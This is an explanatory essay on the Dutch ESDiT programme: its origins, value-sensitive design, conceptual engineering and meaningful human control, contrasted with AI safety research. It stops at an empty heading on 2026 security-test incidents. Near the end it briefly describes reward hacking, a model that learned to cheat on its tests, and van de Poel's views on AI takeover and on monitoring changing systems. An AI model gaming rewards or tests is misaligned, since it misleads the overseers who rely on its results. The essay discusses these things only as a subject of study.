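# ESDiT and Dutch philosophy of technology: its origins in 4TU.Ethics and value-sensitive design, and its distance from AI safety research

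## What is ESDiT, and how did it grow out of 4TU.Ethics?

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a ten-year Dutch research programme on how new technologies unsettle society and the moral concepts used to judge them. A technology is socially disruptive when it prevents important parts of social life, institutions or thought from continuing as before. The usual examples are artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and climate engineering. Philosophers at seven academic institutions lead the work, together with engineers and social scientists. AI is one of their main subjects, but they come from a Dutch tradition of philosophy about engineering and design. That tradition developed separately from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems.

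### Funding, size and dates

ESDiT's main funder is the Dutch Research Council (NWO), which runs the Gravitation scheme for the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. Gravitation pays leading researchers to do fundamental work together for ten years. ESDiT received €17.9 million in August 2019, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. It was one of six winners in a round worth €113.5 million, and the first philosophy project to win a Gravitation grant. The participating institutions add roughly €9 million in matching funds, for a combined budget of €27 million.

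ESDiT's core partners are Twente, Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven. Wageningen University & Research, Leiden University and University Medical Center Utrecht also take part. Leiden University (2019) named two computer scientists, Thomas Bäck and Catholijn Jonker, as its participants. Jonker was also joining Hybrid Intelligence, which won funding in the same NWO Gravitation round (Delft Design for Values, *DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes*, 2019). ESDiT therefore had some contact with AI researchers from the start.

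ESDiT has since grown a good deal. An early job advertisement, AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, listed over fifty researchers in four research lines, three on nature, society and the human condition and a fourth to combine their results. A later notice from the University of Illinois mentioned over sixty researchers. By 2026, a Twente vacancy reposted by University Positions listed over 130 researchers, nine research lines and three workshops for synthesis. The applicants had planned for growth. In its annual report for 2019, the 4TU.Federation, an alliance of the four Dutch universities of technology, expected the project to involve 79 full-time academic posts up to 2024 and 117 from 2025. Because the plan counted full-time posts and the later figures count people, they don't show whether ESDiT outgrew its plan.

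ESDiT runs from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2029. These dates appear in Delft's project record and the University of Twente's 2026 vacancy, but other university web pages differ. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)* lists January 2019 to December 2023, which cannot be right because the grant was awarded in August 2019 and lasts ten years. Twente's *ESDIT* lists September 2021 to August 2025, which may reflect the contracts of local staff.

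### The empirical turn

Philip Brey, who leads ESDiT, has also written a history of the tradition behind it, *Recent Developments in Dutch and European Philosophy and Ethics of Technology*. He writes as a participant, having worked in two of the three departments he describes and co-founded and later directed their joint centre. There is little independent history to compare with his. When Delft's philosophers announced a workshop on their own past, 4TU.Ethics' *The History of Philosophy of Technology* (2026), they remarked that their field has reflected less on how institutions and economic forces shaped it than on technology itself. The 4TU.Federation's annual reports allow some checks on dates and money. They are not fully independent either, since Brey directed the ethics centre in 2016 and 2017, but budget figures are less open to interpretation than a participant's account.

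Brey's account begins with what philosophers call the empirical turn. Earlier philosophers of technology, among them Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Hans Jonas, had asked what modern technology as a whole does to the human condition, and Brey (2010) describes them as thinking it harmful in many ways. From the late 1990s, the Dutch departments turned to studying particular technologies and practices, paying attention to how engineers actually work.

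A national rule introduced in the mid-1990s helped prompt the turn by requiring university research programmes to have a well-defined focus. The philosophy departments at Delft, Twente and Eindhoven each chose technology, independently according to Brey, and each developed its own version of the turn.

At Delft, this approach came from Peter Kroes, who arrived as professor in 1995 to a department of three people, including Brey. Kroes argued that we must understand technology itself before we can properly understand its consequences. Philosophers there therefore drew on the theory of knowledge, ontology and the philosophy of science, and studied the practice of engineering design for its own sake.

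Twente's version kept the consequences at the centre. Hans Achterhuis was building a new programme there after a poor research evaluation, and wanted to know what specific technologies do to people, society and the environment. The department leaned more towards continental philosophy, with ethics, political philosophy and philosophical anthropology at its core. It too was interested in design, but as a way to understand technology's effects. (Brey adds that Achterhuis asked him for ideas and later credited him as an inspiration, which is the sort of detail for which a reader has only his word.)

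Eindhoven, under Anthonie Meijers, stayed closer to Delft, where Meijers had held a part-time post. Its philosophers were mostly analytic and gave less attention to social consequences. They differed from Delft mainly in concentrating on what engineers know rather than how they design.

ESDiT's central question, about what technologies do to society and to moral thought, owes more to Twente's version than to the other two.

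### From 3TU.Ethics to 4TU.Ethics

In 2007 the three universities formed a federation, 3TU, and invited their research groups to propose joint centres of excellence. Kroes, Meijers, Brey and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft, founded the 3TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, or 3TU.Ethics. Van den Hoven was its first director, followed by Brey and then Meijers. Brey writes that all three departments had just received excellent evaluations. For Twente, this has some support in an undated profile of the department, *University of Twente*, which reports that an international committee scored its research 19 out of 20 in 2006.

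4TU.Federation's *Annual Report 2016* (2017) also gives 2007 as the founding year. Brey's memory is less reliable on smaller points. He dates the centre's joint doctoral programme to 2008, but the annual report dates its start to 2010, with an €800,000 grant from NWO.

He also dates both Wageningen's arrival and the change from 3TU to 4TU to 2018, but that is when Wageningen's philosophers joined the ethics centre. The university itself joined the federation on 27 May 2016, and the federation changed its name the same day, as 4TU.Federation's *Wageningen University joins 3TU* (2016) announced. The centre agreed to a plan for the philosophers' entry in 2017, and they became members in January 2018, according to the 4TU.Federation's report for that year. By then the centre had already been using the name 4TU.Ethics for some time.

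The leadership now rotates among the four universities. Marcel Verweij of Wageningen took over from Meijers at the start of 2022, according to 4TU.Federation's *Marcel Verweij (WUR) new Scientific Director 4TU.Ethics* (2022).

### Responsible innovation and the growth of ethics

Kroes had wanted to study technology itself rather than its consequences, but Brey estimates that by 2019 ethics often made up as much as 80% of the departments' research. He attributes this largely to funding, since there were far more grants for the ethics of technology than for any other part of the field. He also mentions the demand for ethics teaching at technical universities and deliberate choices such as founding the centre.

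Much of that money came under the heading of responsible innovation, the idea that research should take account of society's values early, while a technology can still be changed. In the Netherlands, responsible innovation was a funding programme before it became a sizeable academic specialism. NWO's scheme was called MVI, from the Dutch for "socially responsible innovation", and Brey writes that NWO developed it with the ethics centre. The European Union followed by making responsible research and innovation (RRI) a theme of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The European Commission wanted citizens, companies, policymakers and researchers to work together throughout a project, so that the results would fit society's needs and expectations. Within philosophy, RRI mainly funded work on ethics.

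Brey credits van den Hoven with successfully lobbying the Commission to set up the RRI theme, and says that the Dutch scheme partly inspired it. Both claims come from a close colleague, so they warrant a little caution. Van den Hoven certainly had standing in Brussels by spring 2017, when, according to 4TU.Federation's *Annual Report 2017*, he was appointed to the expert group that advises the Commission on the ethics of science and new technologies.

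Brey's funding explanation is easier to check. In 2016 the centre's members raised €5.63 million in research money. Almost nine tenths of it came from two sources, NWO's responsible innovation scheme (€2.37 million) and Horizon 2020 (€2.62 million). Not all Horizon 2020 money was for RRI, and one year is a small sample. In 2017 the members raised much less, and the NWO scheme was the largest source, at €606,000. These figures fit Brey's explanation well, but they cannot confirm the 80% because they cover income, not how researchers spent their time.

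Funding pulled the departments towards ethics, but if Brey is right that the centre helped NWO develop the Dutch scheme, some people in those departments had helped decide what the funding was for and then did the research it paid for.

### What Brey, van den Hoven and van de Poel contributed

Van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft, supplied much of the institutional and political push as the centre's first director and as the advocate of responsible innovation in Brussels. He is also closely associated with design for values, the local form of value-sensitive design. Value-sensitive design is a method for building moral values into a technology while engineers are still designing it. Dutch officials took an early interest in the method. Between 2004 and 2006, the Ministry of the Interior commissioned a project on digital identity systems, and the 4TU.Federation lists the resulting report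 under a title that begins with the Dutch for "value-sensitive design".

Ibo van de Poel, who was not one of the centre's founders, took his doctorate at Twente and then moved to Delft. His career was one of several that linked the departments. He edited the 2015 handbook on ethics and values in technological design with van den Hoven and Pieter Vermaas. He also works on risk, and TU Delft lists a project of his on how much risk is acceptable when people are unsure which moral view is right. In 2019 he was one of ESDiT's five main co-applicants. Delft lists van den Hoven as a participant, but he was not a main co-applicant.

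Brey specialised in assessing technologies while they were still new. 4TU.Federation's *Philip Brey* describes him as among the first to study the ethics of the World Wide Web, virtual reality and facial recognition in depth. He also repeatedly proposed new directions for the field. In *Constructive Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation*, Brey (2016) called for a "societal turn" from reflective philosophy, which analyses technology from within the university, to constructive philosophy, in which philosophers work with companies, engineers and policymakers to improve technologies and the policies that govern them. He was the main applicant on both bids that led to ESDiT.

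### The proposal that won in 2019

The centre submitted its first bid in May 2016 under the title "Ethics and Responsible Innovation of Socially Disruptive Technologies" and asked NWO for €17,438,500. The bid reached the final round of interviews, but NWO did not fund it.

The centre had good reason to try again. The federation had lost its direct government support in 2016, and by 2018 the centre was writing a new strategy with less money. That year it also drew up a research framework around socially disruptive technologies and submitted a second bid with the Ethics Institute of Utrecht University, which brought in moral and political philosophers from outside the technical universities. The title no longer included the words "Responsible Innovation".

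The second bid's much larger total, €26,760,000, apparently includes the matching funds. NWO granted €17.9 million, which was close to what the first bid had requested and about three times what the centre's members had raised in all of 2016.

The proposal summary in TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* keeps much of the older programme. The applicants still wanted frameworks for responsible innovation, and they still planned to assess technologies morally and intervene in their development. They also promised closer collaboration with engineers.

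The applicants complained that the existing field had become fragmented. They proposed general methods of analysis, evaluation and intervention that would work across different spheres of technology, and stated that nobody had done this before. The summary does not explain how the fragmentation arose, but the success of the empirical turn in their own tradition is a plausible cause. Researchers who each study one technology in detail tend to produce separate literatures on robots, nanotechnology and energy, with little to connect them.

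The applicants' larger promise was a "reflective turn". Ethicists normally apply concepts such as autonomy, responsibility or naturalness to a new technology, but the applicants argued that the new technologies put those concepts in question. For instance, asking whether an organism from a synthetic biology laboratory is natural relies on a distinction between nature and artefact that the organism itself makes harder to draw. The applicants concluded that ethicists have to rethink such concepts, and that doing so might change philosophy as a whole as well as the ethics of technology.

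This is slightly at odds with Brey's call, only a few years earlier, to move from reflective to constructive philosophy. The meaning of "reflective" had shifted somewhat, from academic study as opposed to practical involvement in 2016 to a field's examination of its own concepts in the proposal. Even so, the emphasis had moved back towards theory. Brey presented the theory as preparation for practice. In Twente's announcement of the grant, he said that philosophers must update the basic concepts and values before they can use them to study technology. The summary gives no timetable for moving from the first task to the second, and its expected results include both revised concepts and case studies of the new technologies.

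## How does value-sensitive design work, and what did ESDiT add to it?

Value-sensitive design (VSD) starts from the view that a technology's design favours some values over others, even if its designers don't intend it to. Batya Friedman, an American researcher on how people use computers, developed the method with colleagues. *Stakeholder values and platform wars* (Ligtvoet, van de Kaa and colleagues, 2014) recounts one of her early examples, in which educational software built around competitive American schooling did less well abroad, in classrooms where teachers put more weight on cooperation. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, date her work to the early 1990s, while van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, dates its beginnings to the 1980s.

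Friedman divides the work into three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and combine as a project goes on. In the conceptual investigation, they ask whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what people care about and how they behave. In the technical investigation, they study which features support or obstruct those values, and design new features accordingly.

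For an electricity meter, the conceptual work would include noticing that it affects lodgers and visitors as well as the customer who signed the contract. The empirical work would include asking households which readings they would mind sharing, and the technical work would include deciding where the meter stores them.

### From values to design requirements

Philosophers at Delft adapted value-sensitive design (VSD) under the name "design for values". Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven say the two differ in emphasis. VSD, which came from computer science, concentrates on finding out what stakeholders value. Design for values concentrates on getting moral values into working designs, and it came from the ethics of technology.

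Van de Poel also wants a stricter notion of value. Friedman and David Hendry define a value as whatever matters to people in life, and focus on moral matters. Van de Poel accepts this as a rough definition, but points out that discrimination is not morally valuable just because some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender.

His main tool is the values hierarchy, which he set out in 2013. It has general values such as privacy at the top, then norms, which state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and then design requirements that engineers can build to. Designers can work down the hierarchy by asking what a value requires, or up it by asking what each requirement is for. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes a lecture in which he applied the hierarchy to chicken farming.

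Designers first have to decide what they mean by a value such as privacy. Van de Poel finds at least three accounts of privacy for personal data: secrecy, control over who receives the data, and respect for the setting in which people share them. Most people will tell a doctor things that they would keep from an employer. A health app designed for secrecy would collect as little data as possible. One designed for control would let users give and withdraw permission, and one designed to respect the setting would have built-in rules about who may receive what.

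Different values can also lead to incompatible requirements. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags. Van de Poel lists four responses. Designers can score the options on a common scale, set a minimum for each value, reinterpret the values so that the requirements no longer clash, or invent something that removes the conflict.

In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, Van den Hoven (2017) calls people morally overloaded when they cannot meet all their obligations at once. He argues that if an innovation would let them meet all of those obligations later, they have a duty to innovate now. He adds that this duty holds even though they may fail, which makes it an exception to the usual principle that "ought" implies "can".

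Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* reports that Van de Poel's example of a successful invention is the storm barrier in the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in Zeeland. Engineers first planned a dam, which would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After fishermen and environmental organisations objected, they designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The barrier shows that a design can protect both the land and the ecosystem, but the engineers developed it in response to protest.

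### The Dutch smart meter

Van den Hoven uses the Dutch smart electricity meter as an example of designers leaving out a value. The meter records consumption at short intervals and sends the readings to the network operator. The readings can help households save energy and companies predict peaks in demand, but they also reveal when people are at home and asleep.

Consumers had little say in the planning. Ligtvoet and colleagues found that a 2005 study for the government estimated a net gain of €1.2 billion, mainly for citizens, but acknowledged that the consumer's point of view was not a key issue in the consultation.

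*Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes two bills that the Dutch government put to parliament in 2008. They required every household to accept a smart meter, which would send the operator hourly gas readings and quarter-hourly electricity readings. Anyone who refused would risk a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. After the Dutch Data Protection Authority objected, the minister agreed that energy suppliers could receive the detailed readings only with the customer's consent. Daily readings stayed compulsory, and the lower house passed the bills in July.

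The Dutch consumers' association then asked Cuijpers and Koops, legal scholars at Tilburg University, to test the plan against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and the home, and allows the state to interfere only where necessary in a democratic society. They concluded that the government had not shown that the compulsory roll-out, the detailed readings or the daily readings were necessary.

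Their history of the case therefore partly describes their own influence, but the parliamentary record supports it. In the Senate debate recorded in Eerste Kamer's *Energie-efficiëntie* (2009), Senator Reuten pointed out that the authority had applied only Dutch data protection law, and said that the Senate must apply Article 8 itself.

On 7 April 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to accept the bills unless the government changed them. The Senate cannot amend a bill, but it can threaten to reject one until the minister promises an amending bill. The government introduced the changes in 2010, and the Senate passed the whole package in February 2011. Van den Hoven is therefore slightly inaccurate when he writes that the Senate rejected the plan, as are Ligtvoet and colleagues, who in one place date the rejection to 2008.

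The values hierarchy helps show what a meter would have needed to respect both privacy and energy saving. The requirements below combine the alternatives Cuijpers and Koops suggested with the rules in the amended law.

| Value | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Details of home life stay in the home unless residents agree to share them | Keep detailed and daily readings inside the house; send out only what billing, moving house, changing supplier and technical management require; ask consent for anything more |
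| Energy saving | Residents can see what they use in time to change it | Show current use on a display in the home |
| Efficient supply | Operators can predict demand | Send statistical or anonymous data |

Working up the hierarchy shows the weakness of the first bills. The main purpose of the detailed readings was to help households save energy, but the readings did not have to leave the house for that. Cuijpers and Koops thought a home display might work as well as a supplier's website, or better, though they complained that the government had not properly researched the alternatives. Asking what a requirement is for, and whether something less intrusive would do, is very close to the legal test of necessity.

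A display does not help operators predict demand, so they would need some data from outside the home. Van den Hoven cites work by Flavio Garcia and Bart Jacobs on metering with homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate with data they cannot read.

He believes that the trouble would probably not have arisen if the engineers had taken privacy seriously from the start. This is plausible but slightly overstated. He describes a meter that could record consumption every seven seconds and help to reveal which film someone had watched, whereas the proposed legislation required readings every quarter of an hour. Many of the changes the Senate obtained were also legal rather than technical. Residents could now refuse a meter without punishment or ask the operator to stop reading it, and no change to the hardware would have removed the threat of prison for refusing. Some critics still wanted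 more. In Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, Jaap-Henk Hoepman of Radboud University argued that households should have to opt in.

The energy saving was uncertain too. A senator noted in the Eerste Kamer that the minister herself did not regard the expected 2% saving as firm. The two values may have conflicted less than either side supposed.

During a trial roll-out to about 400,000 households in 2012 and 2013, only 2% to 3% refused the revised meter, although some of the rest may have gone along with the default. *Responsible innovation for smart metering standardisation* credits the change in acceptance to the inclusion of privacy and informed consent.

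Van den Hoven's group also studied which values mattered most for acceptance. For the smart meter, these were privacy, active consent and correct data, in that order, according to *Privacy determines whether new technology is accepted in the home* (2014). For a home energy management system, efficiency and ease of use came first and privacy only third, so designers cannot apply one device's ranking even to a closely related device. In the paper by Ligtvoet and colleagues, including van den Hoven, a group of experts ranked the values, so the results are indirect evidence of what households wanted.

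### Which values should count?

In the smart meter dispute, human rights law established that privacy mattered and how strong a reason the government needed to override it. Designers often have no such authority to turn to, which is the main objection to VSD. Noëmi Manders-Huits, who had earlier written an overview of the method with van den Hoven, argued in 2011 that it lacks a normative basis. Designers can record what everyone affected by a technology values and still have no grounds for deciding which of these values should count. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later made the same objection. They want designers to add an explicit ethical theory, preferably a mid-level one that can guide decisions without settling the deepest disputes in moral philosophy.

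Van de Poel replies that other critics make the opposite complaint, that VSD too readily assumes some values are universal. He takes the two complaints together as a sign that designers have to work amid moral disagreement and uncertainty, and he thinks it undesirable to tie the method to one moral theory. He would rather have stakeholders examine their values together, since they may agree on requirements while disagreeing about the reasons. Van den Hoven adds that no technology is neutral, so designers who avoid discussing values leave the choice of values to commercial forces, routine or bad intentions.

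Van den Hoven's argument shows why designers must face the question but doesn't help them answer it. Van de Poel's reply is stronger, though people deliberating together still need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. Jacobs and Huldtgren's proposal looks compatible with his position, because one design team can adopt a mid-level theory without committing everyone who uses the method to it.

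The values a design team agrees on may later change. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, criticise existing approaches for treating values as static, and point out that sustainability was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technologies. A new device can also change what a value means. Google's camera-equipped glasses made people feel intruded on even when the glasses were not recording, so privacy could no longer be only a matter of information.

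### When technology unsettles the concepts

ESDiT's applicants had generalised this last problem in their "reflective turn". The problem matters because designers need a usable concept of privacy, responsibility or freedom before they can derive requirements from it. The programme's introductory book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2023), which van de Poel edited with seven colleagues, defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may lead to its revision.

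One of the book's examples is the mechanical ventilator. From the mid-twentieth century, it could keep a patient's heart beating after brain activity had stopped, so doctors no longer knew whether to classify such a patient as alive or dead. A medical committee considered redefining death and eventually proposed a new concept, brain death.

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual engineering and philosophy of technology*, distinguish three kinds of disruption, which the book also uses.

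A conceptual gap arises when people lack an adequate concept for something new. The book's example is the social robot. People may feel upset when someone kicks one, as they would if someone kicked a person, but they also expect engineers to design it responsibly, and they don't think of a person as something engineers design.

In a conceptual overlap, two conflicting concepts apply to the same thing. A genetically modified tomato, for example, is both natural and artificial. This matters because people in Western societies tend to think of natural things as healthy but wild, and of artificial things as safer and a human responsibility.

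A conceptual misalignment is harder to notice, because people can go on using a concept without difficulty after it stops fitting their values. Responsibility, for instance, traditionally requires control. If an autonomous drone attacks civilians by mistake, its operators may have lacked control, in which case nobody seems responsible. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap", but in the book's terms it is a misalignment. People could accept that nobody is responsible for some harms, or revise the concept of control, as Delft's philosophers did with "meaningful human control".

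The boundaries between the three kinds are not firm. The book does not say which kind brain death is. It looks like an overlap, since the patients seemed both dead and alive, but the committee responded as if there were a gap and added a concept. In the closing chapter, Jeroen Hopster and his co-authors concede that some people may see a gap where others see an overlap. They also point out that disruption depends on the concepts a community starts with. A lifelike robot is less puzzling to people who already believe that objects can have agency.

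### Conceptual engineering in the design process

The book proposes responding with conceptual engineering, which means deliberately introducing, revising or replacing concepts. Philosophers have long done this, but have studied it as a subject in its own right only since about 2000. Some want to improve concepts for political ends. Sally Haslanger, for instance, has proposed new concepts of race and gender as tools against injustice. Hopster and Löhr see a more conservative purpose in the philosophy of technology, usually to preserve a concept's function after circumstances have changed.

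Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven fitted conceptual engineering into the values hierarchy. They found that design for values overlooked the possible need for entirely new concepts and had no general method for choosing between existing ones.

Whether a person can control an autonomous weapon depends on what control means. Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, says control requires the ability to causally influence the outcome, so on his view no one can control a truly autonomous weapon. For Johannes Himmelreich, it is enough that the outcome reliably follows a person's decision to give or withhold an order, and some autonomous weapons could meet that condition.

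Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven propose a method with three phases. Designers first establish what a concept does for the people who use it, either from its typical present uses or from its history. They then ask whether it ought to do that job in the new setting. Finally, they look for the version of the concept that does the job best, which may be a current version, one borrowed from another context or a new one.

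Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven give the example of a non-profit social network whose users want freedom. Designers might take freedom to mean an absence of obstacles, or the ability to direct one's own life. Neither definition is sufficient, they argue, because a powerful platform company could interfere with its users at any time, even if it mostly chooses not to. They therefore borrow a third definition from political philosophy, that freedom means having no master, so even a slave with a kind master is unfree. From this they conclude that the network must be decentralised, perhaps using blockchain.

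The example is less convincing than the method. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven simply assume that the function of the concept of freedom is to mark a desirable relation to the powerful, and they admit that this is simplistic. This assumption makes it almost certain that they will choose the account of freedom as having no master. A designer who thought the concept's function was to protect people from actual interference could end up with a different network.

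### Does revising a concept change the subject?

If a weapon fails the test of control under one definition but passes under another, the designers may have redefined "control" without making the weapon any safer. Peter Strawson made a general version of this objection to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted philosophers to replace vague concepts with exact ones. Strawson thought this changed the subject and left the original problems unsolved.

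Hopster and his co-authors reply with the case of Pluto. Most people believed that the sun had only a few planets. Then new instruments revealed objects similar in size to Pluto in the Kuiper belt, and astronomers expected to find hundreds more. The International Astronomical Union could have accepted them all as planets, but it redefined "planet" to exclude these objects and Pluto. Hopster and his co-authors grant that this changed the subject, but they argue that the change was worthwhile because the new subject was better for science.

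The example of "planet" answers the charge that changing the subject is always pointless, but it does not carry over easily to ethics, because nobody had a claim on the word's old meaning. The relatives of people killed by a drone have a claim to know who is responsible, and a new definition of control meets that claim only if the person it identifies can fairly be blamed.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven have a reply that suits such cases better. They argue that ordinary words are somewhat indeterminate, and that a more exact definition stays on the same topic as long as it serves the same function. John Rawls's theory of justice is still about justice because it provides principles for assigning rights and duties. Defining "just" as "hot" would change the topic. By this test, a new account of control must still do what the old one did, including identifying people whom others can properly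 hold responsible.

The test is hard to reconcile with their second phase, in which designers may decide that a concept should have a different function. They cite Haslanger's work as an example of keeping a concept while changing its function, but by their own standard this would seem to change the topic. Hopster and Löhr's more conservative aim largely avoids the problem.

### What the methods still lack

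Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, which introduced a special issue of seven articles on topics including trust in blockchain applications and the changing concept of nature. There is much less evidence about what happens when designers use these methods. Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there seemed to be few good examples of projects that designed for several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the result. He also knew of no good method for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended.

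ESDiT's own plans show that the work is unfinished. A 2026 Twente vacancy, reposted by University Positions, is for a researcher to develop new methods of ethical assessment. It describes existing approaches as poorly equipped because they concentrate on individual actions or impacts, isolated design choices or fixed lists of values, and often miss changes in institutions, social roles and the shared ideas people use to judge a technology. The wording may be somewhat harsh, since a vacancy is written to justify a project, but fixed value lists and isolated design choices are recognisable weaknesses of VSD as many people practise it.

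The researcher is to produce practical, validated methods, with case studies from several fields of technology. The post lasts three years, preferably starting in September 2026, so the project would finish a few months before ESDiT ends in December 2029.

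## How does this work differ from AI safety and alignment research?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals or values people intend them to have. It is part of AI safety and, like design for values, it starts from the worry that a technology will serve the wrong ends. Alignment researchers usually study how a trained model behaves, while ESDiT's philosophers usually study a technology together with the people and institutions around it, and also question the concepts people use to judge it.

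| | ESDiT and the Dutch tradition | AI safety and alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | A technology with its users, designers and institutions | Mostly the behaviour and inner workings of AI models |
| Methods | Conceptual analysis, case studies, work with designers and stakeholders | Experiments on models, deliberate attempts to make them fail, changes to training |
| Typical result | A revised concept, a framework or a set of design requirements | A measured change in behaviour, or a technique for training or monitoring |
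| Funding | Mainly public research money and the universities' own funds | AI companies, for the research they do themselves, among other sources |
| Publication | Journals and books | Machine learning conferences, preprints and company reports |

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines. A 2016 research agenda then turned broad worries into problems engineers could work on, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well in training without doing what people wanted. AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and social studies of science, and concentrates on fairness and accountability in systems already in use. ESDiT is closer to AI ethics but does not fit neatly within it, because it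 also covers artificial wombs and climate engineering.

Some work belongs to both fields. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that the technical and moral parts of alignment depend on each other. It distinguishes between AI systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. For example, an assistant that obeys a gambling addict may follow their instructions but damage their interests. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, but his paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, the philosophy journal where van de Poel published his account of values in AI the same year.

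### Two meanings of "misalignment"

Alignment researchers do not agree on a definition of alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 computer science papers published up to November 2023 and found their definitions diverse and often shallow. Some researchers define alignment as matching objective functions, the mathematical statements of a system's goals. Others state a broad goal and say little about how to reach it.

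McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as a continuing process between people and AI agents, which has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This is close to van de Poel's view of design, and they cite him on the difficulty of tracing values in opaque systems. However, they excluded papers mainly about governance before choosing 85 for close reading, so their review is a poor guide to how much alignment researchers care about institutions.

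ESDiT's introductory book lists "conceptual misalignment" as one of three kinds of conceptual disruption. It means that a concept no longer fits people's values, whereas misalignment in AI research means that a system's behaviour doesn't fit what people want from it, and either can occur without the other.

### What it means for an AI system to embody a value

In 2020 van de Poel asked how to check whether an AI system respects the values in ethical guidelines. He distinguished intended values, which designers hope to build in, from realised values, which the system serves in use, and placed embodied values between them. A technology embodies a value if it is designed for that value and, as a result, promotes it when used properly.

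A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even though its designers intended it to, and a bread knife does not embody killing just because someone has killed with it. These distinctions help designers decide what to repair. If the design is sound but people use it badly, designers can try to change how people use it. If the design doesn't serve the intended value, they have to change it. If it causes harm nobody foresaw, they may need to add a value to the list they design for.

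Van de Poel applied this account to whole sociotechnical systems, which consist of artefacts, people and institutions (his term for the rules people follow). A hospital could therefore buy a well-designed diagnostic model and still endanger patients by giving doctors no time to check its advice. AI systems also contain artificial agents, which can adapt without human intervention, and technical norms, the coded rules that regulate those agents. An agent that adapts to its surroundings may stop serving a value it originally embodied.

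The requirement that designers intended a value is hard to apply to trained models. Van de Poel considers a recommender system that steadily pushes users into filter bubbles, although nobody designed it to. By his definition, the system doesn't embody the bad value. He argues that once a harm becomes systematic, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody the opposite, good value. This is a reasonable account of designers' duties to people, but alignment researchers also need to describe the tendency itself. A model that has learned to cheat on its tests has a stable disposition that nobody put there on purpose, and much alignment research consists of finding and explaining such dispositions.

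### Controlling a system that changes

Van de Poel's later work comes closer to these concerns. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023), he considered an AI takeover unrealistic for the foreseeable future, but took seriously the possibility that AI systems would develop in undesirable ways. He thought design for values was necessary but insufficient. It makes designers more careful, which helps with effects they could have foreseen, but much less with effects that nobody could have known of or that depend on choices people have yet to make.

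He also rejected machine ethics, the project of building moral reasoning into AI systems so that they limit their own behavior. He argued that nobody understands human moral abilities well enough to reproduce them, and that adding complexity to a system tends to produce more surprises.

He proposes instead a set of "meta-values", including transparency, accountability and reversibility, which apply to how a system changes over time. Developers would monitor the system throughout its working life and keep earlier versions so they could go back if it changed for the worse. He describes introducing AI into society as a moral experiment, in which people cannot foresee everything but can try to keep the system correctable.

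### Meaningful human control

Van de Poel took the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both then at Delft, supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which predates ESDiT.

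Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help an injured person isn't responding to reasons in the right way. Someone who acts after brainwashing may be responding to reasons, but the reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements to decisions that people make through machines.

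The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if the reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

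The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

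Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under control if road planners give it a separate lane. Training and licensing can also help, so designing for control includes designing roads and institutions.

However, control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon, and is to blame because of that control. The tracking condition also leaves designers to decide whose reasons are relevant, which is a long-standing difficulty in value-sensitive design.

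### The 2026 security-test incidents

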